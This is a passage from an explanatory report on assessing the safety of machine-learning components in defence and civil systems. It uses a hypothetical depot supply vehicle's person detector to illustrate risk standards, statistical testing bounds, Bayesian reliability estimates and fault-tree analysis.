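1. Autonomous: the software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing else can detect a problem and intervene in time.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls the hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. This category also covers displays that an operator must act on immediately.
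3. Redundant fault tolerant: a separate person or device has to complete the software's command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition. Some software that only supplies information for critical decisions belongs here too.
4. Influential: the software gives operators safety-related information, but they do not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. No safety impact.

Category and severity together give a software criticality index, where 1 is the most critical:

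| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the analysis and test tasks that engineers must complete. At index 1 they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, index 3 also drops the design analysis, and index 4 leaves only safety-specific testing. An index of 1 means that the engineers have more work to do on the design, not that the design is unacceptable.

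The unguarded supply vehicle's detector is Autonomous, and its failure can kill, so its index is 1. In their sandbox study of delivery robots, Nagy and Sivapragasam judge that engineers probably could not complete all the tasks for a learned function at this index. One of the code-level tasks they cite is modified condition/decision coverage, a form of testing in which engineers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

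Suppose the vehicle brakes if the detector reports a person and the distance is under 30 metres, or if something presses the bumper switch. This rule has three conditions, and four well-chosen tests are enough to cover it, but they do not check whether the detector's report is correct. Testing the detector on every possible input is also infeasible, because even an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has more than 10 to the power of 3,000 possible versions.

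If the team leaves index 1 tasks incomplete, it has to record the software's contribution to system risk as High. The program manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal assessment so that the acquisition executive can accept a High risk. For a learned component, more money may not make the missing work possible, so the remaining options are to accept the risk or change the system.

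Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend changing the system to reduce either the severity of the possible mishap or the software's control. An independent laser scanner that can stop the supply vehicle in time would move the detector to category 2 but leave its index at 1. Several independent safeguards, plus a separate device that must confirm each command to proceed, could move the detector to category 3 and index 2. Nagy and Sivapragasam regard category 3 as the safest available for software whose failure could be catastrophic and that controls dangerous hardware or supplies safety-critical information.

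At index 2, engineers no longer have to analyse the detector's code, but the underlying difficulty remains because they still have to analyse its requirements and design. Nagy and Sivapragasam list as an open question what such an analysis means when even the developer has a limited understanding of the network. The change helps mostly because the vehicle can now stop when the detector is wrong.

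In an optional appendix to the standard, the Department grades a software defect that could contribute to a catastrophic or critical mishap by the number of independent interlocks or human actions that remain to prevent the mishap. The risk is High with none, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. This method requires no failure rate for the software, which makes it attractive for learned components. However, it requires the safeguards to be independent, and it counts a poor interlock the same as a good one.

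Designers can also reduce a learned component's control with fixed limits, such as a top speed. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) call these limits negative requirements and find that US defence acquisition lacks structured methods for developing, managing and testing them. They propose a separate software component that keeps enforcing the limits however often developers change the mission software. Their framework for undersea vehicles is conceptual, drawn from literature and case analyses, so it does not show how much this enforcement would lower the risk.

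### The unfinished revision

The Department has known for years that its standard needs guidance on machine learning. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a January 2021 draft of a successor, MIL-STD-882F. In its cover letter, the Air Force office that wrote the draft called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft added machine learning to the software safety process and defined some contractor tasks, but its AI criticality matrix and AI criticality index, the counterparts of the software tables, were unfinished.

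The draft did not become a standard. In September 2021 the Department chartered a working group to consider whether to revise MIL-STD-882E, replace it with a non-government standard or combine the two approaches. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that technical staff had identified 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. An 882F would follow only if the group recommended a revision and a higher council approved it.

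The Department of Defense issued Change 1 to the standard on 27 September 2023, and a standards catalogue still listed it as the current version in June 2026. DeLuca and Vega connect the change with a programme to reduce harm to civilians. The summary on AcqNotes, an unofficial reference site for acquisition staff, includes a duty to assess hazards from AI and autonomy that the scope of the 2012 edition does not mention. Such a duty would not in itself give engineers a method for assessing those hazards. *System Safety Engineering*, an undated page from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, describes the working group as still updating the standard.

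In the meantime, engineers have written their own guidance. Green describes 14 level-of-rigour tasks that Nagy developed for AI, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Each task consists of questions or considerations for the developers. A team can finish these tasks, unlike a full code analysis, but nobody can yet derive a failure rate from the completed tasks.

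### The British duty to reduce risk

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually speak of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). An employer may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

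Suppose a laser scanner for the supply vehicle costs £30,000 and would prevent 90% of the 0.4 expected mishaps, and half of all mishaps are fatal. The scanner would prevent 0.18 deaths on average. If the assessors value preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is £360,000, so the base has to fit the scanner. A second device that cost £1 million and removed the remaining 0.04 mishaps would prevent 0.02 deaths, a benefit of £40,000. The base could probably refuse the second device because it costs 25 times its benefit, although the courts have set no fixed ratio.

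The American rule sounds similar but treats cost as a constraint. The Department of Defense wants risk at the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". A program manager can therefore cite a fixed budget as a reason not to reduce risk further, whereas a British employer has to show that the scanner would be a grossly disproportionate expense.

The HSE also sets limits on individual risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for a worker in all but exceptional cases, and that a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. On the assumption above, the unguarded vehicle would cause 0.02 deaths a year. If 20 people share the exposure equally, each has a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, which is at the limit. If five loaders share the same exposure, each has a risk of 1 in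 250, four times the limit. The American matrix gives the same grade in both cases because it does not account for how the risk is distributed.

In the British armed forces, duty holders in the chain of command that operates the equipment generally decide whether to accept risks to life, whereas the American scheme gives that decision to acquisition officials. The duty holders rely on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added rules for AI in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It requires defence organisations to have a senior officer responsible for AI and to manage ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life. Existing safety duties still apply, and the policy sets no maximum failure rate for learned components.

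### Numerical targets in civil industry

Civil standards often do set such rates. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a safety function that has to act more than once a year, level 1 allows one dangerous failure in every 100,000 to 1 million hours. Each higher level is ten times stricter, and the strict end of level 4 is one in a billion hours. If the supply vehicle operates for 2,000 hours a year, its detector's 0.2 misses a year amount to one in 10,000 hours, which is ten times the most that level 1 allows.

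The standard uses a different scale for a safety function that has to act no more than once a year. A guard that acts only when the detector misses somebody would qualify, since that happens about once in five years. Suppose the base wants to cut expected mishaps from 0.04 to 0.00001 a year. The guard may then fail on at most 1 demand in 4,000, which corresponds to level 3. Designers can build conventional guards to that level, so the numerical target, like the American software index, encourages them to place most of the safety burden outside the learned component.

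The best-known target is in aviation, where a failure condition that could destroy a large airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from past accidents. Serious accidents had occurred about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about one in ten of them, or one per 10 million flight hours. Regulators divided this allowance equally among the roughly 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions they assumed an aircraft has.

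The aviation authorities do not ask developers to demonstrate that failure rate for software alone. Developers instead follow DO-178C, which has its own levels of rigour, the highest of which includes modified condition/decision coverage. A neural network therefore causes much the same problem in an airliner as in a weapon. Demonstrating the failure rate directly by testing would also be difficult, because it would take so many failure-free hours.

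Car makers use ISO 26262, which grades hazards by severity, exposure and how easily the driver can control the situation. LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, recommend its safety measures and analyses for military electronics but find that its risk levels do not align directly with those of MIL-STD-882E. A supplier therefore cannot simply translate a top automotive rating into the military standard's Medium or Low.

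The newer standards for machine learning specify processes and evidence more than failure rates:

- ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It extends the existing automotive standards to the data, training and monitoring of learned components. A PAS is a publicly available specification, a provisional kind of document that ISO later has to revise, convert into another type of standard or withdraw.
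- SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been preparing a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still a draft in mid-2025.
- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and opened them to public comment. They cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leave more autonomous systems for later.

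EASA's order of work follows the same reasoning as the American control categories, that software errors are less dangerous when a person can overrule the software. These documents can help the supply vehicle's engineers organize their evidence, but none gives them a way to show that the detector misses fewer than 1 person in 4 million. For that, they still need an estimate of the failure rate.

### US policy in 2025 and 2026

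The safety standard stayed much the same, but US defence leaders changed the conditions under which people test AI and accept its risks. The Pentagon's office for operational test and evaluation independently oversees the testing of major systems. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The services already conducted most tests themselves, and the cut left fewer outsiders to check their work.

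In his AI memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth put more emphasis on speed, claiming that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). He called for the department to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Courtney, a naval engineering officer, points out that approval to run software on the services' networks routinely takes three to six months or longer. That approval deals largely with security, so a programme that meets the 30-day goal still has safety work to do.

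The memorandum also creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The board could in principle waive MIL-STD-882E and the levels of acceptance authority, since both come from departmental documents, but that possibility does not by itself change who accepts a High risk. A reorganisation that the department announced in November 2025 may have more practical effect. Program executive officers are to be replaced by portfolio acquisition executives, who will have wider powers to trade cost, schedule and performance against each other and would presumably take over accepting Serious risks.

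Congress has pushed towards common standards of evidence. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 required the department to set up a cross-functional team by June 2026 to assess AI models. The team must develop a department-wide framework of performance standards and testing procedures. Courtney explains that a common framework is needed because each service's test authority decides for itself how large a sample must be, which statistical methods count and which hostile scenarios to try. If the Air Force certifies an AI system that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy does not have to read the evidence before evaluating a version for ship turbines.

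A 2024 departmental manual on testing AI-enabled systems, which predates these changes, requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, according to Courtney. For the supply vehicle, the base or its test agency would need its own images of people in the depot, including the crouching loaders, and could not rely on images the detector's developer had set aside. Faster updates add to this work, because every retrained detector needs a new risk estimate.

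## Estimating a learned component's failure rate from tests

The supply vehicle's engineers cannot calculate the detector's miss rate from its code or specification, so they have to run the detector and count its misses. A test with no misses is the simplest to interpret.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the chance that the detector misses a person in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the chance that it finds everyone in n encounters is (1 − p) to the power n. With p at 1 in 10,000, the detector would get through 100 encounters without a miss 99 per cent of the time, so a clean result would reveal almost nothing. A longer clean run is harder to put down to luck. By convention, engineers reject the idea that the miss rate is p or worse once the chance of a clean run is 5 per cent or less:

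(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p = 1/10,000 takes 29,956 encounters without a failure. The vehicle meets 2,000 people a year, so the test would take about 15 vehicle-years of driving. The number of encounters needed is approximately n = 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Engineers call the result 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a detector with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass the test at most 1 time in 20. People often misread it as a 95 per cent probability that the tested detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, but that probability also depends on what the engineers knew before the test.

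Many good detectors would fail the test. A detector that misses 1 person in 100,000, a tenth of the target rate, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one miss in 29,956 encounters. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a detector needs a miss rate of about 1 in 284,000. The team can permit one miss if it lengthens the test to about 47,400 encounters, or two if it lengthens it to about 63,000. It has to choose the number of permitted misses in advance, because extending the test every time the detector misses somebody gives a bad detector extra chances to pass.

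Stricter targets soon become impractical to test. Suppose the base wants the detector and a guard together to miss no more than 1 person in 10 million, which would lower the collision hazard from High to Serious on the American matrix. Testing the whole vehicle would take about 30 million encounters without a miss, or 15,000 vehicle-years. Testing the detector and the guard separately takes far fewer encounters, but the team can multiply the two failure rates only if the parts fail independently.

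### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 set out this limit for conventional software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a typical requirement for critical software, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure gives only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

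Butler and Finelli also examined whether reliability growth models could shorten testing. Programmers usually repair a program after each failure, and these models extrapolate from the resulting improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

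Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that rarely has to act but that engineers can test quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. The supply vehicle's detector partly fits this description, since engineers can replay recorded encounters. At a tenth of a second each, 30 million encounters would take 35 days. The hard part is obtaining 30 million different encounters in realistic proportions and establishing where the people were in each one. Butler and Finelli also point out that checking the answer often makes a test slower than normal operation.

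Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, treat probability as degree of belief. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a program and watches it run for some time without failure, the chance that it will run equally long again without failure is only 50 per cent for that observer. After 15 clean years, the base would therefore put the chance of a miss in the next 15 at 50 per cent. The observer would have to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

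Strong prior beliefs about a component's reliability would shorten the test, but Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who requires a median time to failure of a million hours, and tests for only a thousand, must essentially believe before testing that the component meets the requirement. Civil standards have not resolved this problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety integrity level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

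The best-known application is to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths. At the American rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would take 400 years to drive.

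The time needed depends on the size of the fleet and how rare the harm is. A fleet of 2,500 cars would cover the 275 million miles in about six months, but the public would be sharing the road with them before their safety was established. People in the United States suffer 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match that rate. Road testing can therefore support a claim about injuries much sooner than one about deaths.

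### Adding what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock calculate as if nothing were known about a car except its mileage. In practice, developers also have design reviews, simulations and experience with earlier models. A Bayesian calculation can combine such knowledge with test results, but it normally needs a probability for every possible failure rate (a complete prior distribution), which few engineers could justify.

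Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of prior belief, not a full prior distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement. The method finds the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test and reports that confidence, so unstated assumptions cannot raise it.

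Suppose that, before testing, the vehicle's engineers are 80 per cent confident that the detector misses no more than 1 person in 100,000. They want to become 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than 1 in 10,000. The least favourable distribution puts the 80 per cent exactly at 1 in 100,000, where a good detector is most likely to fail the test, and the other 20 per cent just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad one is most likely to pass. After n clean encounters, their confidence is:

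0.8 × (1 − 1/100,000)^n / [0.8 × (1 − 1/100,000)^n + 0.2 × (1 − 1/10,000)^n]

This reaches 95 per cent at about 17,300 encounters. The result depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Confidence in 1 in 100,000 before the test | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

If the engineers start out 50 per cent confident in the claim, they need more encounters than the zero-failure bound requires. Unlike that bound, the Bayesian result is a probability that the claim is true.

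The engineers also need some prior confidence that the failure rate is below the target. If they are 80 per cent confident in 1 in 10,000 and know nothing more, the least favourable distribution places the good detectors exactly at the target and the bad ones just above it. Testing cannot distinguish the two, so their confidence stays at 80 per cent however long they test. To support the stricter target of 1 in 10 million, engineers who were already 90 per cent confident in 1 in 100 million would need another 8.3 million clean encounters, which is over 4,000 vehicle-years.

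Published assessments of the method are also cautious. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that it could make the required mileage feasible if confidence in the vehicle is already relatively high. One of the researchers who used the method to revisit Kalra and Paddock's problem writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list message, that "strong claims remain hard to prove".

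The starting confidence therefore needs evidence other than the test results that the engineers are about to add, because otherwise they would count the same evidence twice. A record of success with the same development process is one possible source, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it adds little. If a process has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is 92 per cent, provided the new project resembles the old ones.

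Aviation has a much longer record. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that software meets its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the requirements themselves. Person detectors have no comparable record, and a developer's general optimism is no substitute for one. Several years of logged encounters from an earlier version of the same detector, in similar depots, would be a better basis.

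*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for building up such a record safely, called confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer deploys vehicles in stages. Conservative inference gives a lower bound on the chance that the vehicles will run without failure over a fixed future period. As safe operation accumulates, the bound rises and the developer can deploy more vehicles. Deployment might start with one vehicle on night shifts, when few people are about. The early stages would still expose some people to a risk that nobody had yet measured well.

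### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 29,956 encounters is correct only under five assumptions about the tests.

Each encounter has to be an independent trial. A camera that films 1,000 people for one second each, at 30 frames a second, produces 30,000 images. But if the detector treats all 30 frames of a person alike, the team has run only 1,000 tests, and a result with no misses supports only a miss rate below 1 in 334. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may depend on one another. Its model includes a separate, unknown probability that a failure is followed directly by another, and the assessor states how confident they are that the tests are dependent.

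The tests also have to match the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 50,000 on clear days but 1 in 500 in fog or at night:

| | Miss rate | Share of tests | Share of winter encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1 in 50,000 | 96% | 80% |
| Fog or night | 1 in 500 | 4% | 20% |
| Overall miss rate | | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 2,400 |

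The tests give an overall miss rate of 0.96 × 1/50,000 + 0.04 × 1/500, or about 1 in 10,000. With the winter shares, the same sum gives about 1 in 2,400, and expected mishaps rise from 0.04 to 0.17 a year. Even a small error in the shares matters, because if fog and night make up 5 per cent of encounters instead of 4 per cent, the overall miss rate is 20 per cent higher. A team that tested only on clear days would get an even less accurate estimate, because this detector would have a 55 per cent chance of completing 29,956 clear-day encounters without a miss.

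More tests of the same kind cannot correct this error. The team has to find out how often fog and darkness occur, for example from weather records and shift rosters, and recalculate the overall miss rate from the separate miss rates whenever those frequencies change.

Correct labels are just as important, because the team can count misses only if it knows where the people were. If both the labeller and the detector overlook a loader crouching in the shadows, the team records a success. If labellers notice only half of the detector's misses, a test that records no misses and appears to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 really shows only that the rate is below 1 in 5,000. Labels that mark a person where there is none are easier to detect but take time to resolve. A detector exactly at the target would miss about 3 people in 30,000 images. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the team has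 to sort out 300 bad labels before it can trust a count of 3.

The calculation also applies only to one fixed version of the software, so retraining the detector resets the count of clean encounters to zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could make the program. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes conservative methods that let engineers reuse evidence from before a change if they can justify believing that the change was an improvement. That belief is easier to justify for a small change to conventional code than for a retrained network. Operating conditions can also change while the detector stays the same, which is a reason to repeat the estimate during service.

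Finally, the estimate holds only if nobody is trying to defeat the detector. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 applies to people who dress and move normally. An intruder who has found a coat pattern that the detector ignores will succeed nearly every time, and this can't be predicted from the miss rate among ordinary loaders. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) separate conditions that do not depend on the machine, such as weather, from those that respond to it, and suggest assuming a reasonable worst case for the second group. On a guarded base, that might mean assuming that the detector always misses a deliberate intruder and separately estimating how often one would get in.

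### Scores that are not failure rates

Developers usually have several numbers that look like failure rates, the most common being benchmark accuracy. It measures performance on published images, whose mix of situations is unlikely to match the depot's. A benchmark also counts objects in single images, whereas the vehicle needs to find each person before it is too late to brake. The detector may miss someone in one frame and find them a tenth of a second later, so the benchmark can make it look less reliable than it is. If the benchmark has no images of loaders crouching behind pallets, it can also overstate the detector's reliability.

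A detector's own confidence scores can also be misleading as an estimate of its failure rate. A neural network typically attaches a number between 0 and 1 to each object it reports. Engineers can adjust these scores so that, on average, objects with a score of 0.99 are real 99 per cent of the time, but this average can hide poor performance in some conditions. Among objects scored 0.99, the detector could be right 99.8 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent in fog, and the score would still look accurate overall if fog made up 2 per cent of the cases. The scores also leave out any person the detector misses completely, because it reports no object to score.

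Robustness tests check whether a component's output changes when engineers alter an image slightly, perhaps by adding noise. A detector that misses the crouching loader in the original image and in every altered copy gives a stable output but is wrong every time. Another detector might change its output under noise that the vehicle's camera never produces. These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but to derive a failure rate from them, engineers would also need to know the correct output and how often each disturbance occurs.

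### Estimating each situation separately

A requirement such as "no more than 1 miss in 10,000" is incomplete unless it states how confident the engineers must be. Suppose one detector misses 1 person in 10,000 tests and another misses 10 in 100,000. Both observed rates equal the limit, but at 95 per cent confidence the tests show only that the first detector's true miss rate is below about 1 in 2,100 and the second's is below about 1 in 5,900. If the requirement specified 95 per cent confidence, neither team could meet it without more evidence or a better detector.

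Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply this kind of reasoning to each situation separately. Their method divides the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, by features such as weather and time of day. For each combination, engineers count r successes and s failures and turn them into three numbers that add up to 1:

- belief that the component works: r / (r + s + 2)
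- disbelief: s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty: 2 / (r + s + 2)

The expected success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty. With no data, the uncertainty is 1 and the expected rate is one half. If the engineers are unsure which situation an observation belongs to, they split it between the possible situations by probability. For example, if there is an 80 per cent probability that a miss happened in fog, they add 0.8 to the failures in fog and 0.2 to those in clear weather. They then get an overall estimate by weighting the estimate for each situation by how often that situation occurs.

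Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates converged on the true values. The simulation obeyed the method's own assumptions, so this mainly confirms that the arithmetic works. They then trained an object detector, YOLOv12-Large, on road images from the BDD100K data set and evaluated it on the 10,000 images of the validation set. For people, they obtained these results:

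| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled estimate looks precise but hides poor performance in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations by weight, the expected share stayed at 0.653, but the uncertainty was about 21 times as large as in the pooled estimate. Some of the extra uncertainty comes from situations with few images, and some from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs.

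The misses in the table are not failures on demand, because the data set includes people who are far away or mostly hidden. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that missing a nearby, fully visible pedestrian is more serious, but they count all misses equally.

They class fog at dawn or dusk as a situation in which performance appears adequate but the evidence is thin. This seems too generous. A standard 95 per cent interval for 5 successes in 22 attempts runs from about 8 to 45 per cent, so the detector probably performs worse there than in clear daylight. The interval would be wider if the 22 people appeared together in only a few images, because the attempts would not be independent.

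When Herd and colleagues varied the starting assumption for fog from pessimistic to optimistic, the expected share moved only from 0.217 to 0.283, and in clear daylight it hardly changed. Wrong weather labels had a larger effect. As more clear-day results went into the fog category by mistake, the fog estimate rose towards the clear-day one. Even a small amount of mislabelling had a visible effect because there was so little fog data.

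For the supply vehicle, the method would show where evidence is missing but would not reduce the amount needed. The engineers would need 9,998 encounters without a miss in a single situation to bring its expected miss rate down to 1 in 10,000. Ten yes-or-no features, such as rain, darkness and crouching, create 1,024 situations, and covering them all at that rate would take more than 10 million encounters. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping situations to limit this growth. They acknowledge that the method never discounts old data and cannot account for situations missing from the list.

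### Simulating rare events

Simulation can supply encounters that a depot produces only once in several years. Nearly all data from a safe system are uneventful, so they contain little information about failures. He and colleagues call this the "curse of rarity". Simulating ordinary traffic does not solve the problem, because failures are then as rare in the simulation as in the depot.

Engineers can instead simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose nearly all of the vehicle's remaining failures occur when someone crouches behind a pallet in fog. This happens in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the detector and guard together then miss 1 person in 1,000. The overall rate is:

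1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million

The engineers would need to simulate about a billion ordinary encounters to observe 100 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 20 per cent. If they simulate only encounters with crouching people in fog, they need about 100,000 runs. They then multiply the failure rate from those runs by 1/10,000, the share of real encounters that involve crouching people in fog.

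That saving depends on knowing how often the dangerous situation really occurs and where the failures are, and the simulator cannot supply either. If people crouch behind pallets in fog in 1 of 2,000 encounters, the true rate is five times the estimate. A situation that nobody simulates is also missing from the result, just as an unlisted hazard is. Engineers can reduce this second problem by keeping some runs for ordinary encounters, though they will find only the more common surprises that way.

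The simulated images also have to affect the detector as real ones would. He and colleagues warn that differences between simulated and real systems can lead engineers to underestimate the risk. For example, computer-generated fog might leave sharper outlines than real fog and make people easier to detect. He and colleagues propose a different standard, provable probabilistic safety, under which developers would prove that the residual risk is below a stated threshold, then lower the threshold as the system improves. The proposal is a research programme, and such a proof would still have to account for the difference between the simulator and the real world.

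### The Pentagon's 2025 test guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) advises government test teams on many of these problems. Its central recommendation is to examine average and worst-case performance separately, because a good average is weak evidence about a learned component's worst errors.

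Testers of conventional equipment often test a limited set of conditions and interpolate between them. If a radio works at 10 and 30 degrees, it probably works at 20. The Department warns that learned components can change their output sharply between two tested points, so interpolating tends to make them look more predictable than they are. It recommends adding sequential red-teaming, in which testers search for failures and use each result to choose the next test.

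The two kinds of test need separate records. A red team might make the supply vehicle's detector fail in 40 of 100 attempts, but this doesn't mean its miss rate is 40 per cent, because the team chose situations in which it expected failure. The base still has to account for these failures in its risk estimate, so for each one the engineers have to ask how often the situation arises in the depot and add it to the operational profile if it is missing.

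The Department also tells testers not to rely only on the mean time between failures. Because software does not wear out and a learned component's errors vary unpredictably in timing and size, the Department calls for new reliability measures and for keeping the full history of test results. Testers should first check whether the data are correctly labelled, cover the whole intended mission and are statistically representative of it. These checks correspond to the assumptions about labels and the operational profile that the zero-failure bound depends on.

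Finally, testers should check that developers are pursuing the right measure. The guidebook gives the example of a contractor who earns a bonus when its chemical agent detector detects attacks. The contractor then has a reason to make the detector so sensitive that false alarms render it useless. The supply vehicle's developers could similarly reduce the miss rate with a detector that classifies every shadow as a person. The vehicle would pass its test, but it would then stop so often that the depot's staff would be tempted to switch the detector off.

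## Calculating system risk from components, guards and shared failures

The detector's failure rate describes only one part of the supply vehicle, but the base has to accept or refuse the risk of the whole vehicle. Engineers calculate that risk by combining the failure rates of the parts in fault trees and event trees. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to find out whether two safeguards tend to fail on the same occasions. This matters because a guard that fails whenever the detector does adds no safety.

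### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the mishap and works backwards to its causes, which engineers join with gates. An AND gate requires every cause below it to occur, so the probabilities multiply if the causes are independent. An OR gate requires only one, so the probabilities of rare causes roughly add up.

The base now fits a guard, a conventional range sensor that stops the vehicle when anything solid comes too close in front. It contains no machine learning and fails on 1 demand in 1,000. For a single encounter, the fault tree looks like this:

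1. The vehicle seriously injures or kills the person if it does not stop AND the person does not jump aside or get off lightly (1 in 5).
2. The vehicle does not stop if nothing triggers the brakes OR the brakes fail.
3. Nothing triggers the brakes if the detector misses the person (1 in 10,000) AND the range sensor fails (1 in 1,000).

If the two sensors fail independently and the brakes always work, the ten-year figure falls from 0.4 to a thousandth of that:

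20,000 encounters × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/5 = 0.0004 expected mishaps

The tree also shows that both sensors act through the brakes, so a brake failure makes both ineffective. If the brakes fail on 1 stop in a million, brake failures add 0.004 expected mishaps, ten times the figure for the sensors. Engineers therefore search the tree for single failures that can cause the mishap by themselves. The rest of the calculation leaves out the brakes to focus on the two sensors.

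Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, build a fault tree for a self-parking car that might hit a pedestrian. They link each event to the conditions that affect it. Snow and the car's speed each affect both pedestrian detection and braking. A late detection that would be harmless on dry ground can be fatal on snow, so engineers cannot treat detection and braking as unrelated. The car also has an emergency brake, but it acts only when the learned object detector detects an obstacle, so it gives no protection if the detector misses the pedestrian.

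### Event trees and the guarded vehicle

An event tree runs forwards, from a triggering event to its possible outcomes. For example, 10,000 guarded vehicles might meet 200 million people over ten years, and the detectors might miss 20,000 of them. The range sensors stop the vehicle in all but 20 of these cases, and 4 of the 20 end in serious or fatal harm. That is again 0.0004 mishaps per vehicle.

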